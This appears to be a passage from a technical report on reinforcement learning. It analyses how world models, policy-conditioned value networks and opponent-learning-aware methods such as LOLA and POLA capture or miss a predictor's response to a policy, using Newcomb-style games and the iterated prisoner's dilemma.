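That slope error still multiplies over time. Westenbroek and colleagues prove that if the effect of a change is multiplied by at most α per step, and the model's derivatives are wrong by at most Δ, the bias over T steps is at most of order T²α^TΔ when α exceeds 1 and TΔ when α is below 1. They therefore build a stabilising controller into the policy. In the earlier example, subtracting half of the current state at each step would reduce the growth factors from 1.1 and 1.15 to 0.6 and 0.65. The total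 effect of a one-unit change on all later states would then be 2.5 in reality and 2.9 in the model, however long the trajectory.

Westenbroek and colleagues used simple physics equations instead of a learned model. Their equations for a small racing car left out drag and a steering bias, but 2.2 minutes of real driving were enough to clearly improve the car's tracking of a figure-eight. A four-legged robot, modeled only by its position and heading, took 5.9 minutes.

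Fröhlich and colleagues also combine real data with a model, but to generate better imagined trajectories. To predict what follows a new state and action, their method takes the recorded next state and adds the model's prediction for the new state and action minus its prediction for the recorded ones. If the new state and action are the same as the recorded ones, the prediction is exactly what happened. This correction made little difference on one set of simulated robots, but on another set the agents learned good policies with it and almost nothing without it. The agents in these tests learned from the imagined data without backpropagating through the model.

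The other repair changes how the model is trained. Abachi, Ghavamzadeh and Farahmand (2021), in *Policy-Aware Model Learning for Policy Gradient Methods*, fit the model by minimising ‖∇J(θ) − ∇Ĵ(θ)‖, the distance between the policy gradient estimated from real data and the one computed with the model. An ordinary model uses part of its capacity on details that don't affect the gradient, such as the movement of leaves beside a road. In a three-state environment, when the researchers limited the models' capacity, policies trained with the gradient-matched model lost much less performance than those trained with an ordinary model. In a control task with no irrelevant inputs, ordinary training was faster, but gradient matching did better once the researchers added enough random inputs.

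A gradient-matched model is accurate only near the policy it was trained for, so it needs regular refitting. Abachi and colleagues prove that after the policy moves from θ to θ′, the gradient error is at most the original error plus a constant times ‖θ − θ′‖.

### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Methods still commonly predict states with one system and calculate derivatives with another. *First Order Model-Based RL through Decoupled Backpropagation* (2025) runs the policy in an accurate simulator and takes derivatives from a learned model along the simulated trajectory. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) replaces the simulator with a large diffusion model, a type of network often used to generate images. Backpropagating through that model would take too much computation, so a smaller network supplies the derivatives. The error in the derivatives therefore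 depends on the smaller network, even when the large model's predictions are realistic.

Backpropagating through long imagined trajectories is also practical if their gradients are limited. *Trust What Repeats* (2026) trains humanoid robots to copy recorded movements by backpropagating through 32 model steps, with 4,096 trajectories in each update. It caps the size of each trajectory's gradient so that a few trajectories with exploding derivatives can't dominate the average. *Dream-MPC* (2026) uses gradients to improve a planned sequence of actions while the agent is acting. It penalises uncertain predictions, reuses earlier plans, and outperforms an equivalent planner that doesn't use gradients.

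Dreamer 4, the agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft by practising inside a world model. The agent used only recorded data and never played the real game during training.

### What happens when the environment contains a predictor

The transition models in the papers by Clavera, Zhang, Fröhlich and Abachi take a state and an action as inputs, but not the policy. The numerical Newcomb game with a perfect forecaster shows how this omission affects an agent facing a predictor. The derivations from here on are this report's own.

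If all the data come from the policy q = 0.5, the forecaster fills the opaque box half the time. The model learns that one-boxing earns 5 on average and two-boxing earns 10. These figures are correct for that policy, but the model applies them to every policy. Its estimate of the average reward is therefore 5q + 10(1 − q), whose derivative of −5 includes only the direct term.

The agent therefore one-boxes less often. When q falls to 0.4, the model predicts that average reward will rise from 7.5 to 8, but it falls to 7 because the forecaster fills the box less often. Refitting the model at q = 0.4 gives predicted rewards of 4 for one-boxing and 9 for two-boxing, so the derivative is still −5 and the agent keeps moving towards two-boxing.

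An inequality from Fröhlich and colleagues describes this failure well. The true improvement from an update is at least the improvement the model predicts, minus the model's errors about the new policy's reward and the old policy's reward. In the step from 0.5 to 0.4, the predicted improvement is 0.5, the error for the new policy is 1, and the error for the old policy is 0. The lower bound is therefore −0.5, which equals the true improvement. Their correction can't help because it reduces the error for the old policy, which is already zero.

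Neither repair restores the response term. Derivatives along real trajectories are still derivatives with respect to states and actions. Gradient matching makes the model reproduce an ordinary policy gradient estimated from real data. That gradient is −5 in this game and omits the response term, so a model that matched it perfectly would omit the term as well.

### Pooled data

World models often learn from data collected under more than one policy. The general algorithm that Fröhlich and colleagues describe fits a single model to the data from all the agent's past policies. A model that doesn't take the policy as an input behaves differently when trained on this mixed data than when trained on data from one policy.

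Suppose that half the rounds come from q = 0.5 + d and half from q = 0.5 − d, again with a perfect forecaster. A one-boxing round comes from the higher policy with probability 0.5 + d, and the box is then full with probability 0.5 + d. It comes from the lower policy with probability 0.5 − d, and the box is then full with probability 0.5 − d. Among one-boxing rounds, the box is therefore full with probability

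(0.5 + d)² + (0.5 − d)² = 0.5 + 2d².

Among two-boxing rounds, the probability is 2(0.5 + d)(0.5 − d) = 0.5 − 2d². The model's average rewards are then 5 + 20d² for one-boxing and 10 − 20d² for two-boxing. The difference, −5 + 40d², is positive only if d exceeds √(1/8), or about 0.354.

| d | Model's reward for one-boxing | Model's reward for two-boxing | Estimated derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | −5 |
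| 0.1 | 5.2 | 9.8 | −4.6 |
| 0.3 | 6.8 | 8.2 | −1.4 |
| 0.4 | 8.2 | 6.8 | +1.4 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | +5 |

When d is 0.4, the model rates one-boxing higher because it treats a correlation with the policy as an effect of the action. Two-boxing actually earns 5 more on average under both policies (14 versus 9 when q = 0.9, and 6 versus 1 when q = 0.1). One-boxing looks better in the pooled data only because most one-boxing rounds come from the q = 0.9 policy, for which the box is usually full.

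More generally, if the forecaster's response has slope s and the policies in the data have mean q̄, the estimated derivative is

−5 + 10s · var(q) / (q̄(1 − q̄)).

The fraction is the share of the variation in actions that comes from differences between policies. This is regression dilution again, because a single action is a very noisy measurement of the policy. Even when the data are spread evenly over every policy from 0 to 1, the fraction is only 1/3 and the derivative is −1.7. With the classic stakes, however, the fraction only has to exceed 0.001, and in the two-policy case it does once d exceeds about 0.016.

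A positive derivative obtained this way may not stay positive. Suppose the agent starts with the data for d = 0.4, moves to q = 0.95 and adds its new rounds to the pool. Once the new rounds make up about 83% of the data, the variation between policies is too small and the model favours two-boxing again. An agent that discards old data could therefore alternate between the two choices.

The model's derivative can also be positive when the true one is negative. The data would look the same if there were no forecaster, but someone happened to fill the box 90% of the time while the agent used q = 0.9 and 10% of the time while it used q = 0.1. The model would again give +1.4, although the true total derivative would be −5.

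### Giving the model the policy or its history

Now suppose the model receives q as an input along with the action. From the same two policies, it can learn that two-boxing adds 5 under either policy, and that each action earns 8 more when q is 0.9 than when it is 0.1. If it interpolates linearly, its derivative with respect to the policy input is 10. Backpropagation adds this to the −5 from the change in the agent's actions and gives the correct total of +5. With enough data, this works for any d above zero.

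A stop-gradient on the policy input would bring the derivative back to −5. A flexible network can still have the wrong slope between the observed policies. A policy label also can't distinguish a forecaster from a coincidence in timing unless the agent switches between policies at random. Representing a policy with millions of parameters as an input to the model is a further problem.

A history of the agent's past actions is easier to supply. If the predictor itself responds to that history, the past actions are causes of its behaviour, and an ordinary world model whose state includes the history can capture the response. Suppose the predictor fills the box with probability equal to the fraction of the last 10 rounds in which the agent one-boxed. Each time the agent one-boxes, it then gives up 5 now and adds 1 to the expected reward in each of the next 10 rounds, a net gain of 5 without discounting.

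The gradient includes those gains only if the imagined trajectory is long enough. Without a critic, actions near the end of the trajectory get little credit for later rounds. Summed over all the actions, the derivative is negative for trajectories of up to 10 rounds, zero for 11 and positive for longer ones. A critic that also takes the history as input could supply the missing gains, but its derivatives would have to be accurate.

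If the forecaster reads the policy directly, the history is only evidence about the policy. The model can still learn that a history of one-boxing goes with a full box. Changing θ changes all the imagined actions and therefore the imagined history, which restores part of the response term. Regression dilution limits the gain, as it did for the analyst who estimated each policy from a log of past choices. In that example, 100 choices per policy gave a derivative of about +3.1.

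That figure assumes that the whole history consists of imagined actions. But an imagined trajectory starts with a history of actions the agent has already taken, and changing θ does not alter them. With 100 remembered actions and a trajectory of 32 steps, imagined actions make up only about 16% of the history on average. The derivative per step falls from +3.1 to about −3.7, so the agent learns to two-box unless a critic compensates.

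When the forecaster counts the last 10 rounds and there is no critic, agents learn to two-box if trained on short trajectories and to one-box if trained on long ones. A researcher who tries several values of the horizon H and keeps the one with the highest real reward will therefore choose a long horizon, and this search is a form of policy-level selection.

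## Value networks that take the whole policy as input

A gradient computed through a world model omits the response term if the model doesn't take the policy as an input. A value network can replace the world model. It takes a description of the whole policy and predicts the policy's return, the total reward from an episode. Backpropagating from this prediction to the policy's parameters estimates dJ/dθ without computing the direct and response terms separately.

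### Policy Evaluation Networks

Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Evaluation Networks*, trained such a network on a collection of policies whose returns they had measured. They first needed a compact way to describe a policy. A list of its weights can be very long, and it hides how the layers depend on each other. They used a fingerprint instead, which consists of the policy's outputs on a fixed set of artificial inputs called probing states. With 20 probing states and two possible actions, a fingerprint has 40 numbers, however many weights the policy has. (Learned opponents known as detectives question a policy in a similar way.)

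The probing states start as random noise, and training adjusts them together with the value network's weights. For a linear policy, fingerprints give the value network nothing it couldn't compute from the policy's raw weights θ, because the policy's output at a probing state s is θᵀs, which is also what a hidden unit with weights s would compute from θ.

To produce training data, the program runs each policy for many episodes and sorts the returns into equal buckets. The network learns to predict the share of returns in each bucket. If ψᵢ is the predicted share for bucket i and gᵢ is the bucket's midpoint, the estimated return and the ascent step are

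Ĵ(θ) = Σ ψᵢ(θ) gᵢ and θ ← θ + β∇Ĵ(θ),

where β is the step size and the value network stays frozen. The estimate is a weighted average of midpoints, so it can never exceed the highest one. For a policy better than anything in the data, the level is therefore too low, but the slope can still point the right way.

Harb and colleagues compared the network's learned gradients with the exact ones in a problem with two states and two actions. After the network was trained on 20 random policies, its gradients were close to the exact ones, with a few differences near the edges of the policy space. Gradient ascent reached the optimum with either set of gradients.

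The next test was Cart Pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. Harb and colleagues generated 1,000 random policies, ran each for 100 episodes and discarded those that averaged more than 30 out of 100. They started ascent from five new random policies. Linear policies reached about 70 in 100 steps. For policies with a hidden layer, ascent failed when the value network received the flattened weights. With fingerprints, all five policies came close to the maximum in 400 steps.

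In Swimmer, a simulated worm has to move forward. The training set contained 2,000 policies with 500 episodes each. All five ascents finished above the published scores of three standard algorithms, and the best reached about 250. The comparison is not quite fair, because those algorithms discount later rewards too heavily for this task.

Gradient ascent through the frozen value network needs no new experience, but choosing the final policy does. The algorithm measures the policy's real return after each step and, at the end, keeps the policy with the highest return. Because this selects among whole policies, it could favour those that draw a good response from a predictor even if the network's gradients were inaccurate.

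### Raw weights and two routes for the gradient

Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Parameter-Based Value Functions*, give the value network the policy's raw weights θ as input and keep training the network while the agent learns. In the simplest version, V(θ), the program adds random noise to the weights, runs one episode, and stores the noisy weights with the return. It then refits the network to the stored pairs and takes several gradient steps on θ to increase the predicted return. A second version, V(s, θ), predicts the return from a given state s. In both versions, the gradient reaches the policy only through the value network's policy input.

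The third version, Q(s, a, θ), predicts the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Its update also keeps the ordinary action gradient. For a policy that always takes the action a = π(s; θ), the program averages the following over recorded states:

(∂π/∂θ)ᵀ · ∂Q/∂a + ∂Q/∂θ.

The first term measures how θ affects value through the current action. The second holds that action fixed and measures θ's other effects on value, which in an ordinary environment come through later actions. When Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber removed the second term, performance fell significantly in Swimmer and less in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

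*What About Inputing Policy in Value Function* (2020) gives the value network a learned summary of the policy to make its estimates more accurate. *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (Bai, Han and colleagues, 2025) says that the practical version of this method leaves the policy update of PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, unchanged. No gradient passes through the policy input, so the update is the same as it would be with a stop-gradient on that input.

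The raw-weight networks did well on some tasks and failed on others. With linear policies in Swimmer, V(θ) reached a final return of 350. A random search over weights reached 334, and DDPG, a standard algorithm that uses only the action gradient, reached 146. In Reacher, where a simulated arm must touch a target, DDPG reached −4.4 with two-layer policies, while all three raw-weight versions ended near −10.6. Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber suspect that Reacher is hard to solve by searching over weights.

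A later version in *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) combines this continuing training with fingerprints, using 200 probing states to describe policies with about 70,000 weights. It outperformed DDPG on every task tested except HalfCheetah and Walker. In HalfCheetah, DDPG benefited from being able to credit parts of an episode, whereas a network trained on whole returns gets one number per episode.

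Because a fingerprint depends only on outputs, the value network can also improve a kind of policy it was not trained on. After training on deep policies whose best return was 360, it guided a new linear policy to 345. In another test, a new policy trained only to copy a good Swimmer policy's actions at three probing states earned 355, compared with 364 for the original. This result reflects Swimmer as much as fingerprints, since a task that depends on three decisions is unusually easy to summarise.

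### Larger tasks

Bohlinger and Peters (2025), in *Massively Scaling Explicit Policy-conditioned Value Functions*, trained V(θ) to control Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and compared it with two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC. The method needed at least 2,048 copies of the environment running in parallel. Raw weights worked better than fingerprints in these tests, the opposite of the result in Cart Pole, so the best way to describe a policy is still unsettled.

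Bai and colleagues use the term functional critic for a value network that takes a state, an action and the policy as inputs. Their critic represents the policy by its outputs and some of its internal activations at 512 learned probing states. They train ten policies and ten critics together, and the gradient passes through both the action and the policy input. On eight tasks with simulated dogs and humanoids, the system matched or exceeded the average return of the best baseline, a strengthened version of SAC or TD3.

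It is unclear how much of this success comes from the policy input. The experiments did not separate its effect from the effect of training many policies at once, and the system did more computation per update than the baselines. Bai and colleagues cite a 2023 benchmark in which earlier methods in this family could not compete with TD3, and they found the same in their own preliminary attempts.

### How the response term can enter

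All these experiments used ordinary control tasks or image classification, without a predictor. The claim that the networks could capture a response term is therefore an inference from how they are trained.

In the Newcomb game with a perfect forecaster, a policy that one-boxes with probability q earns 5 + 5q on average. A network fitted to the returns of several policies would learn a slope of +5, which is the total derivative. The network has no input or output for the forecast, and the programmer need not know that a forecaster exists, because the returns used for training already include the forecaster's response to each policy.

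The extra noise is modest in this game. With 100 rounds at each of q = 0.45 and q = 0.55, the slope estimated from returns has the wrong sign about 26% of the time, only slightly more often than when the agent observes the box. Learning from returns alone is much harder with thousands of weights, because each episode gives only one number from which to estimate the effect of every weight.

Fingerprints could capture some responses that depend on hypothetical behaviour. The agent may never visit a probing state, so the network could learn that other drivers respond to what a car would do in a situation that never arises. But a fingerprint cannot distinguish two policies whose outputs are the same everywhere, even if a predictor treats them differently.

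Whether the gradient includes the response term depends on the training data and the path it is computed through. The table shows what each method would compute in the Newcomb game if its network fitted the data perfectly and the policies in the data were varied but similar.

| Method | Training data | Route of the gradient | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Evaluation Network or V(θ) | Returns of whole episodes | Policy input | +5 |
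| V(s, θ) | Rewards stored with the policy that earned them | Policy input | +5 |
| Q(s, a, θ) | Rewards stored with the policy that earned them | Action and policy input | −5 + 10 = +5 |
| Policy summary with PPO | Returns of current and past policies | Action | −5 |
| Functional critic | Recorded rewards reused for every current policy | Action and policy input | about −5 |

The functional critic loses the response term even though its gradient passes through the policy input. Bai and colleagues pair every replayed step with all ten current policies and train the critic as if each policy would have received the recorded reward. This is valid, and saves a lot of data, when rewards depend only on states and actions. In the Newcomb game, however, the critic is trained as if changing the policy did not change the contents of the box, so its slope with respect to the policy input is zero. Faccio,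 Kirsch and Schmidhuber avoid this problem by storing each step with the weights of the policy that produced it.

Even V(θ) can learn the wrong derivative when the predictor responds slowly. Suppose the forecaster responds to the agent's average policy over many recent episodes, while the agent adds fresh noise to q in every episode. The forecaster never reacts to the noise, so within a short period the returns have a slope of −5 in q. Over a longer period in which the average policy also moves, the noise biases the estimated derivative (regression dilution), which is positive only if the average policy has varied more than the noise. Recording q exactly does not help, because the forecaster has not responded to that q. The agent has to keep each altered policy long enough for the forecaster to adjust to it.

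### Ascent beyond the training policies

The main weakness of these methods is that ascent leads to policies unlike those in the training set, where nothing constrains the network's slopes. In the car example, a car that drives carefully on a fraction θ of days earns 8 + 2θ − 4θ² once other drivers have responded. A straight line fitted to policies between θ = 0 and θ = 0.2 has a slope of 1.2 and is accurate to within 0.03 in that range. Ascent along the line passes the true optimum at θ = 0.25 and continues to θ = 1, where the line predicts 9.2 but the car earns 6.

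Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber regularly observed the same rise and fall in returns when they trained new policies through a frozen network. They attribute the decline to the policies' weights moving into regions that the network's training data did not cover. In one Swimmer test, they trained the network on a fixed dataset in which the best policy earned a return of 58. New policies trained through the network reached 237 before falling to 167.

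Deep policies did much worse, and recovered the main agent's performance only in simple environments and early in training. By the end of training, the stored policies were very far from the random ones where ascent began. Training the value network for longer can therefore make it less useful for improving a new policy.

Gradient ascent through a value network can find policies much better than any in its training data. Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues trained a value network on random image classifiers that recognised at most 12% of handwritten digits. Ascent through it produced a classifier with about 65% accuracy. In Swimmer, linear policies trained through a frozen V(θ) averaged a return of 297, while the best policy seen in training earned 225. However, a programmer can't tell in advance where this extrapolation will stop working.

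The simplest safeguard is to test the policy in the real environment. Harb and colleagues suggest taking only a limited number of steps, improving several policies in parallel and periodically testing whether performance is still rising. In the car example, such tests would stop the ascent near θ = 0.25.

Training the network continually on fresh episodes helps more, because the data keep up with the policy as it changes. Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber think this makes the problem less likely in their main experiments, where the network mostly evaluates policies close to the current one. The noise added to the weights must be small enough not to ruin the policies. In Ant, Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 made positive returns very rare, so they reduced it. Bohlinger and Peters scale the noise to the size of each weight.

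The methods differ in how they treat old data. Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber sample evenly from past policies, which helps the network stay accurate in regions of policy space that training has left. Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues favour recent policies, because early failures would otherwise make up most of the stored data. Bohlinger and Peters use only fresh data. Fresh data have a further advantage if the predictor is learning, because it might now respond differently to the same policy, making the old return out of date.

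Bohlinger and Peters also clip every weight to between −0.1 and 0.1, which stops gradient ascent from increasing the weights without limit. The slopes inside those limits can still be wrong. For a policy with 70,000 weights, even a linear fit needs returns from more than 70,000 different policies to determine every slope from the data alone.

*Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis* (2026) searches over learned, compact codes for policies instead of raw weights. The distance between two codes reflects the difference between the policies' value functions, so a small step between codes should change performance only slightly, which is not true of a small step in the weights.

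Bai and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop trusting the network. They assume that the true value is a weighted sum of known features, φ(π, s, a) · ξ*, and that the critic has learned the weights ξ. The error in its gradient is then the average over states of

Σ_a [∇π(a | s) · φᵀ(ξ − ξ*) + π(a | s) · (∇φ)(ξ − ξ*)].

The first part is level error, weighted by how the action probabilities change. The second part is slope error with respect to the policy input. Both depend on the same difference, ξ − ξ*, so accurate values also limit the slope error, provided the data cover the relevant features. A ripple like the one in the Newcomb game can't arise unless the features contain it.

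As the policy moves away from the one at which the critic was last evaluated, the algorithm calculates how much φ and ∇φ could each magnify the error, and re-evaluates the critic when the larger of the two factors exceeds 2. This calculation requires features known in advance, but in a neural network the features are learned. Bai and colleagues left the re-evaluation rule out of the system they tested on dogs and humanoids.

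## Differentiating through another agent's learning step

The methods so far fit a predictor's response from examples. When the predictor is another learning agent, a programmer can instead write its next learning step as a formula and differentiate that formula. The optimizing agent then needs far less evidence about how the predictor responds, but it has to assume how the predictor learns.

### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

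In each round of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each receives −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 0 and the cooperator −3. Whatever the other player does, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so a player in a single round always does better by defecting.

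Over many rounds, players can reward and punish each other. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Defecting once against a tit-for-tat player gains 1 in that round but loses 2 in the next, when the tit-for-tat player retaliates. Two tit-for-tat players average −1 per round, while two players who always defect average −2.

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained agents that remember only the previous round. Each policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. When both agents followed the gradient of their own expected reward, which the paper calls naive learning, they learned to defect and received an average reward of −1.98.

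### The LOLA update

Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) adds a response term. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the agent and the opponent, and let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) be their expected discounted rewards. The agent assumes that the opponent is about to take one naive learning step,

Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂,

where η is the opponent's learning rate. It then tries to maximise its reward after that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), which for a small step is roughly

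V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂.

The opponent's step depends on θ₁ because V₂ does. Differentiating with respect to θ₁ therefore gives three terms:

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂) · ∂V₁/∂θ₂ + (∂²V₁/∂θ₁∂θ₂) · Δθ₂.

The first term is the direct term, the only one a naive learner uses. The second is the response term, which here is a meta-gradient. Its mixed derivative, multiplied by η, is the rate at which the opponent's step changes with the agent's policy, and ∂V₁/∂θ₂ is the agent's gain per unit of that change. The third term adjusts the direct term to account for the opponent's step. LOLA drops the third term and updates θ₁ by adding the sum of the first two, multiplied by the agent's own learning rate.

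LOLA makes no difference in a single round. If the agent cooperates with probability x and the opponent with probability y, the opponent's reward is V₂ = −2 − y + 2x. The mixed derivative ∂²V₂/∂x∂y is zero, so the opponent moves towards defection at the same rate whatever the agent does.

Memory changes this. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability r after the opponent has cooperated and never after it has defected, so that r = 1 is tit-for-tat apart from the first move. The opponent cooperates with probability y in every round. Average rewards per round are then

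V₁ = −2 − ry + 2y and V₂ = −2 − y + 2ry.

The direct term is −y, since reciprocating always lowers the agent's payoff. The opponent's step is η(2r − 1), so the opponent learns to cooperate more if r is above 1/2 and less if r is below. The response term is 2η(2 − r). With r and y both at 0.5, LOLA's derivative is −0.5 + 3η, so a LOLA agent with η above 1/6 reciprocates more, while a naive learner reciprocates less and less.

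Dropping the third term can change the sign of the derivative. At r = 1, y = 0.5 and η = 0.3, LOLA's derivative is +0.1, but the full derivative is −0.2, because the opponent is about to cooperate more often and reciprocating will reduce the agent's payoff more. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) differentiate V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) directly, which keeps the third term, and report that this generally works better.

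LOLA can also lead an agent to exploit its opponent. With η = 0.3 and both players moving in small steps, the example settles at r = 0.5 and y = 0.9. The agent earns −0.65, more than mutual cooperation would give it, and the opponent earns −2.

Foerster and colleagues' experiments show a milder version of the same thing. With exact derivatives, a LOLA agent averaged −1.28 against a naive learner, which averaged −1.54. Two LOLA agents playing each other did better, averaging about −1.05 each, and mostly played tit-for-tat. When the agents had to estimate derivatives from sampled games, LOLA agents averaged −1.17 against each other, and naive learners averaged −1.98 against each other.

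The sampled version estimates the mixed derivative by multiplying the opponent's reward by the derivatives of the log-probabilities of both agents' actions, then averaging the product. This gives it the slope without trying different policies to see how the opponent reacts. In the Newcomb game, sampled actions held no information about the slope. They do here because the LOLA agent knows the opponent's objective and sees its rewards, so it can work out which way learning will push the opponent.

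### Replacing the opponent's parameters with an estimate

The update above requires θ₂, which a real opponent would hardly hand over. Foerster and colleagues' version with opponent modelling fits a policy to the opponent's observed actions by maximum likelihood:

θ̂₂ = argmax over θ₂ of Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t; θ₂),

where a_t is the opponent's action in situation s_t. The agent keeps refitting the model to recent data, since the opponent is changing, and uses θ̂₂ wherever the update calls for θ₂.

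They tested this in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Agents that take every coin average zero points, and about half the coins they take are their own colour. About 80% of the coins collected by LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters were their own colour, compared with about 60% for LOLA agents that used opponent modelling.

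That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhao and colleagues found that the original code always gave the red agent the coin when both agents reached it at the same time, and they describe the original results as irreproducible. In their corrected game, a later version of LOLA quickly learned to defect even with access, though they also changed the networks and shortened the episodes.

They also found a problem that remains even when the estimated policy is perfect. Many sets of parameters produce the same behaviour, but how much a gradient step changes that behaviour depends on the parameters. In the example above, suppose the opponent adjusts the log-odds of cooperating instead of the probability y. At y = 0.5, a step with the same η moves y a sixteenth as far. With r = 0.5 and η = 0.3, the agent's derivative falls from +0.4 to about −0.44. An agent that knew y exactly but guessed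 the wrong parameters behind it would get the sign of this derivative wrong. In the terms used earlier, it would have no level error about the current policy but a large slope error about the response.

Foerster and colleagues mention that an opponent's hidden units could be in any order. Reordering them is harmless because the sums in the update stay the same, but rescaling some parameters relative to others changes those sums.

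### POLA

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, proximal LOLA (POLA), measures steps by how much they change behaviour. The opponent's assumed new policy maximises

V₂(π₁, π₂′) − β_in · D(π₂, π₂′),

where D is a divergence, a measure of how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones, and β_in sets the penalty for moving. The agent chooses its own new policy in the same way, maximising V₁ minus a similar penalty, with the opponent's new policy treated as a function of its own. Nothing in either problem refers to parameters except through the policies they produce. If each maximum is unique, two models of the opponent that behave identically must therefore lead to the same update. In practice, POLA approximates the maxima with repeated gradient steps, so the invariance is only approximate.

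In the most informative comparison, each agent has an exact copy of the other's current behaviour, which removes sampling noise, and only the form of the opponent model varies. The agents' own policies are tables of five numbers. In the altered table, changing one parameter shifts the probability of cooperating in all five situations, but the table can still represent every policy. The entries are the learned probabilities of cooperating after each outcome, averaged over 20 runs.

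| Algorithm and opponent model | Both defected | Only the agent defected | Only the opponent defected | Both cooperated | First move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, for reference | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| LOLA, table | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| LOLA, altered table | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| POLA, table | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
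| POLA, neural network | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| POLA, altered table | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

LOLA worked with a neural network as its opponent model and failed only with the altered table. It did much worse when the agents' own policies were neural networks, even with full access to each other's parameters. In that setting, LOLA agents cooperated 15% of the time on the first move and 41% of the time after mutual cooperation, compared with 68% and 99% for POLA agents. Lack of access to the opponent's parameters was therefore not LOLA's main difficulty in this game. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the agent's own update is more sensitive to parameters than the opponent's assumed step, which usually points towards defection.

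POLA also worked with larger policies that use the full game history. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, agents that learned a model of their opponent behaved much like agents with access to the opponent's actual policy. In the Coin Game, they cooperated slightly less, probably because of noise in the learned models.

However, these models had a lot of data. Between sets of updates, the agents played 200 batches of 2,000 games of 50 rounds each, or 20 million rounds in total. They also observed each other's rewards and knew the rules of the game. An agent that met a stranger for a few hundred rounds would have a much noisier model, and these tests don't show how well POLA would do with it.

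### Assuming the wrong way of learning

An agent can model its opponent's current policy accurately and still mispredict how the opponent will update it. The simplest such error is assuming the wrong learning rate. LOLA's response term is proportional to the assumed learning rate η, so an agent that assumes twice the true rate doubles the term.

In experiments, η is often tuned rather than estimated. Zhao and colleagues searched over η and the agent's own learning rate, and for their main comparison reported the settings that most often led to tit-for-tat. In effect, η became a weight on the response term. Because the search compared the results of whole training runs, it was a form of policy-level selection, even though the algorithm being tuned follows only local derivatives.

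The agent also may not know what its opponent wants. In *Opponent Learning Awareness and Modelling in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games*, Rădulescu, Verstraeten and colleagues (2020) study games with several kinds of payoff, as when two firms negotiating a contract care about price, delivery time and functionality. Each player sees the payoffs but not how the other weighs them, so the agent can't calculate the opponent's gradient, ∂V₂/∂θ₂. Their method instead estimates the opponent's policy at successive times, divides each change by an assumed learning rate to estimate the gradient, and fits a Gaussian process, a flexible regression model, to predict that gradient from both players' policies.

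The agent then no longer has to assume the opponent's objective, or even that the opponent uses gradient ascent. But it must again get a slope from a fitted model, with all the difficulties of the Newcomb game. In one version, the agent estimates each policy from 100 actions. For a policy near 50%, the estimated log-odds have a standard error of 0.2, so the difference between two estimates has a standard error of about 0.28. Dividing this difference by the assumed learning rate of 0.2 raises the error to 1.4, and the Gaussian process has at most 50 such records to average out the noise.

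Even if the agent correctly predicts the opponent's next learning step, looking one step ahead may not be enough, because the opponent will keep learning. Best Response Shaping addresses this by training the agent against a learned opponent that responds to the agent's whole policy.

### Sampling bias in the meta-gradient

Even if the agent has the opponent's policy and learning rule right, it usually has to estimate the opponent's step from a finite number of games. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2021) trace two kinds of bias to this estimation in *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. Their analysis covers many meta-gradient methods, including LOLA, where the inner loop is the opponent's learning and the outer loop is the agent's.

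Compositional bias arises because the average of a function is generally not the function of the average. The estimate θ̂ of the opponent's new parameters may be right on average, but the agent puts it into a nonlinear formula for its own gradient, and the result can be wrong on average. If the opponent takes K steps, Liu and colleagues bound the average size of the resulting error by

C₀ · ((1 + αc)^K − 1) · σ / (c√n).

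In this bound, α is the opponent's learning rate, n is the number of games used to estimate each step, and σ is the largest standard deviation of a gradient estimate from a single game. The constant c limits how fast the opponent's gradient changes with its own parameters, and C₀ limits how fast the agent's gradient changes with the opponent's final parameters. The bound for one step is C₀ασ/√n, so halving it takes four times as many games. If αc is 0.1, the bound is about 6 times as large for five steps as for one, and about 16 times as large for ten.

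The bound can overstate the bias because it limits the typical size of the errors, including those that cancel out. In the example with r and y, the agent's reward is linear in y, so the errors cancel and the bias is zero as long as the estimated steps stay between 0 and 1.

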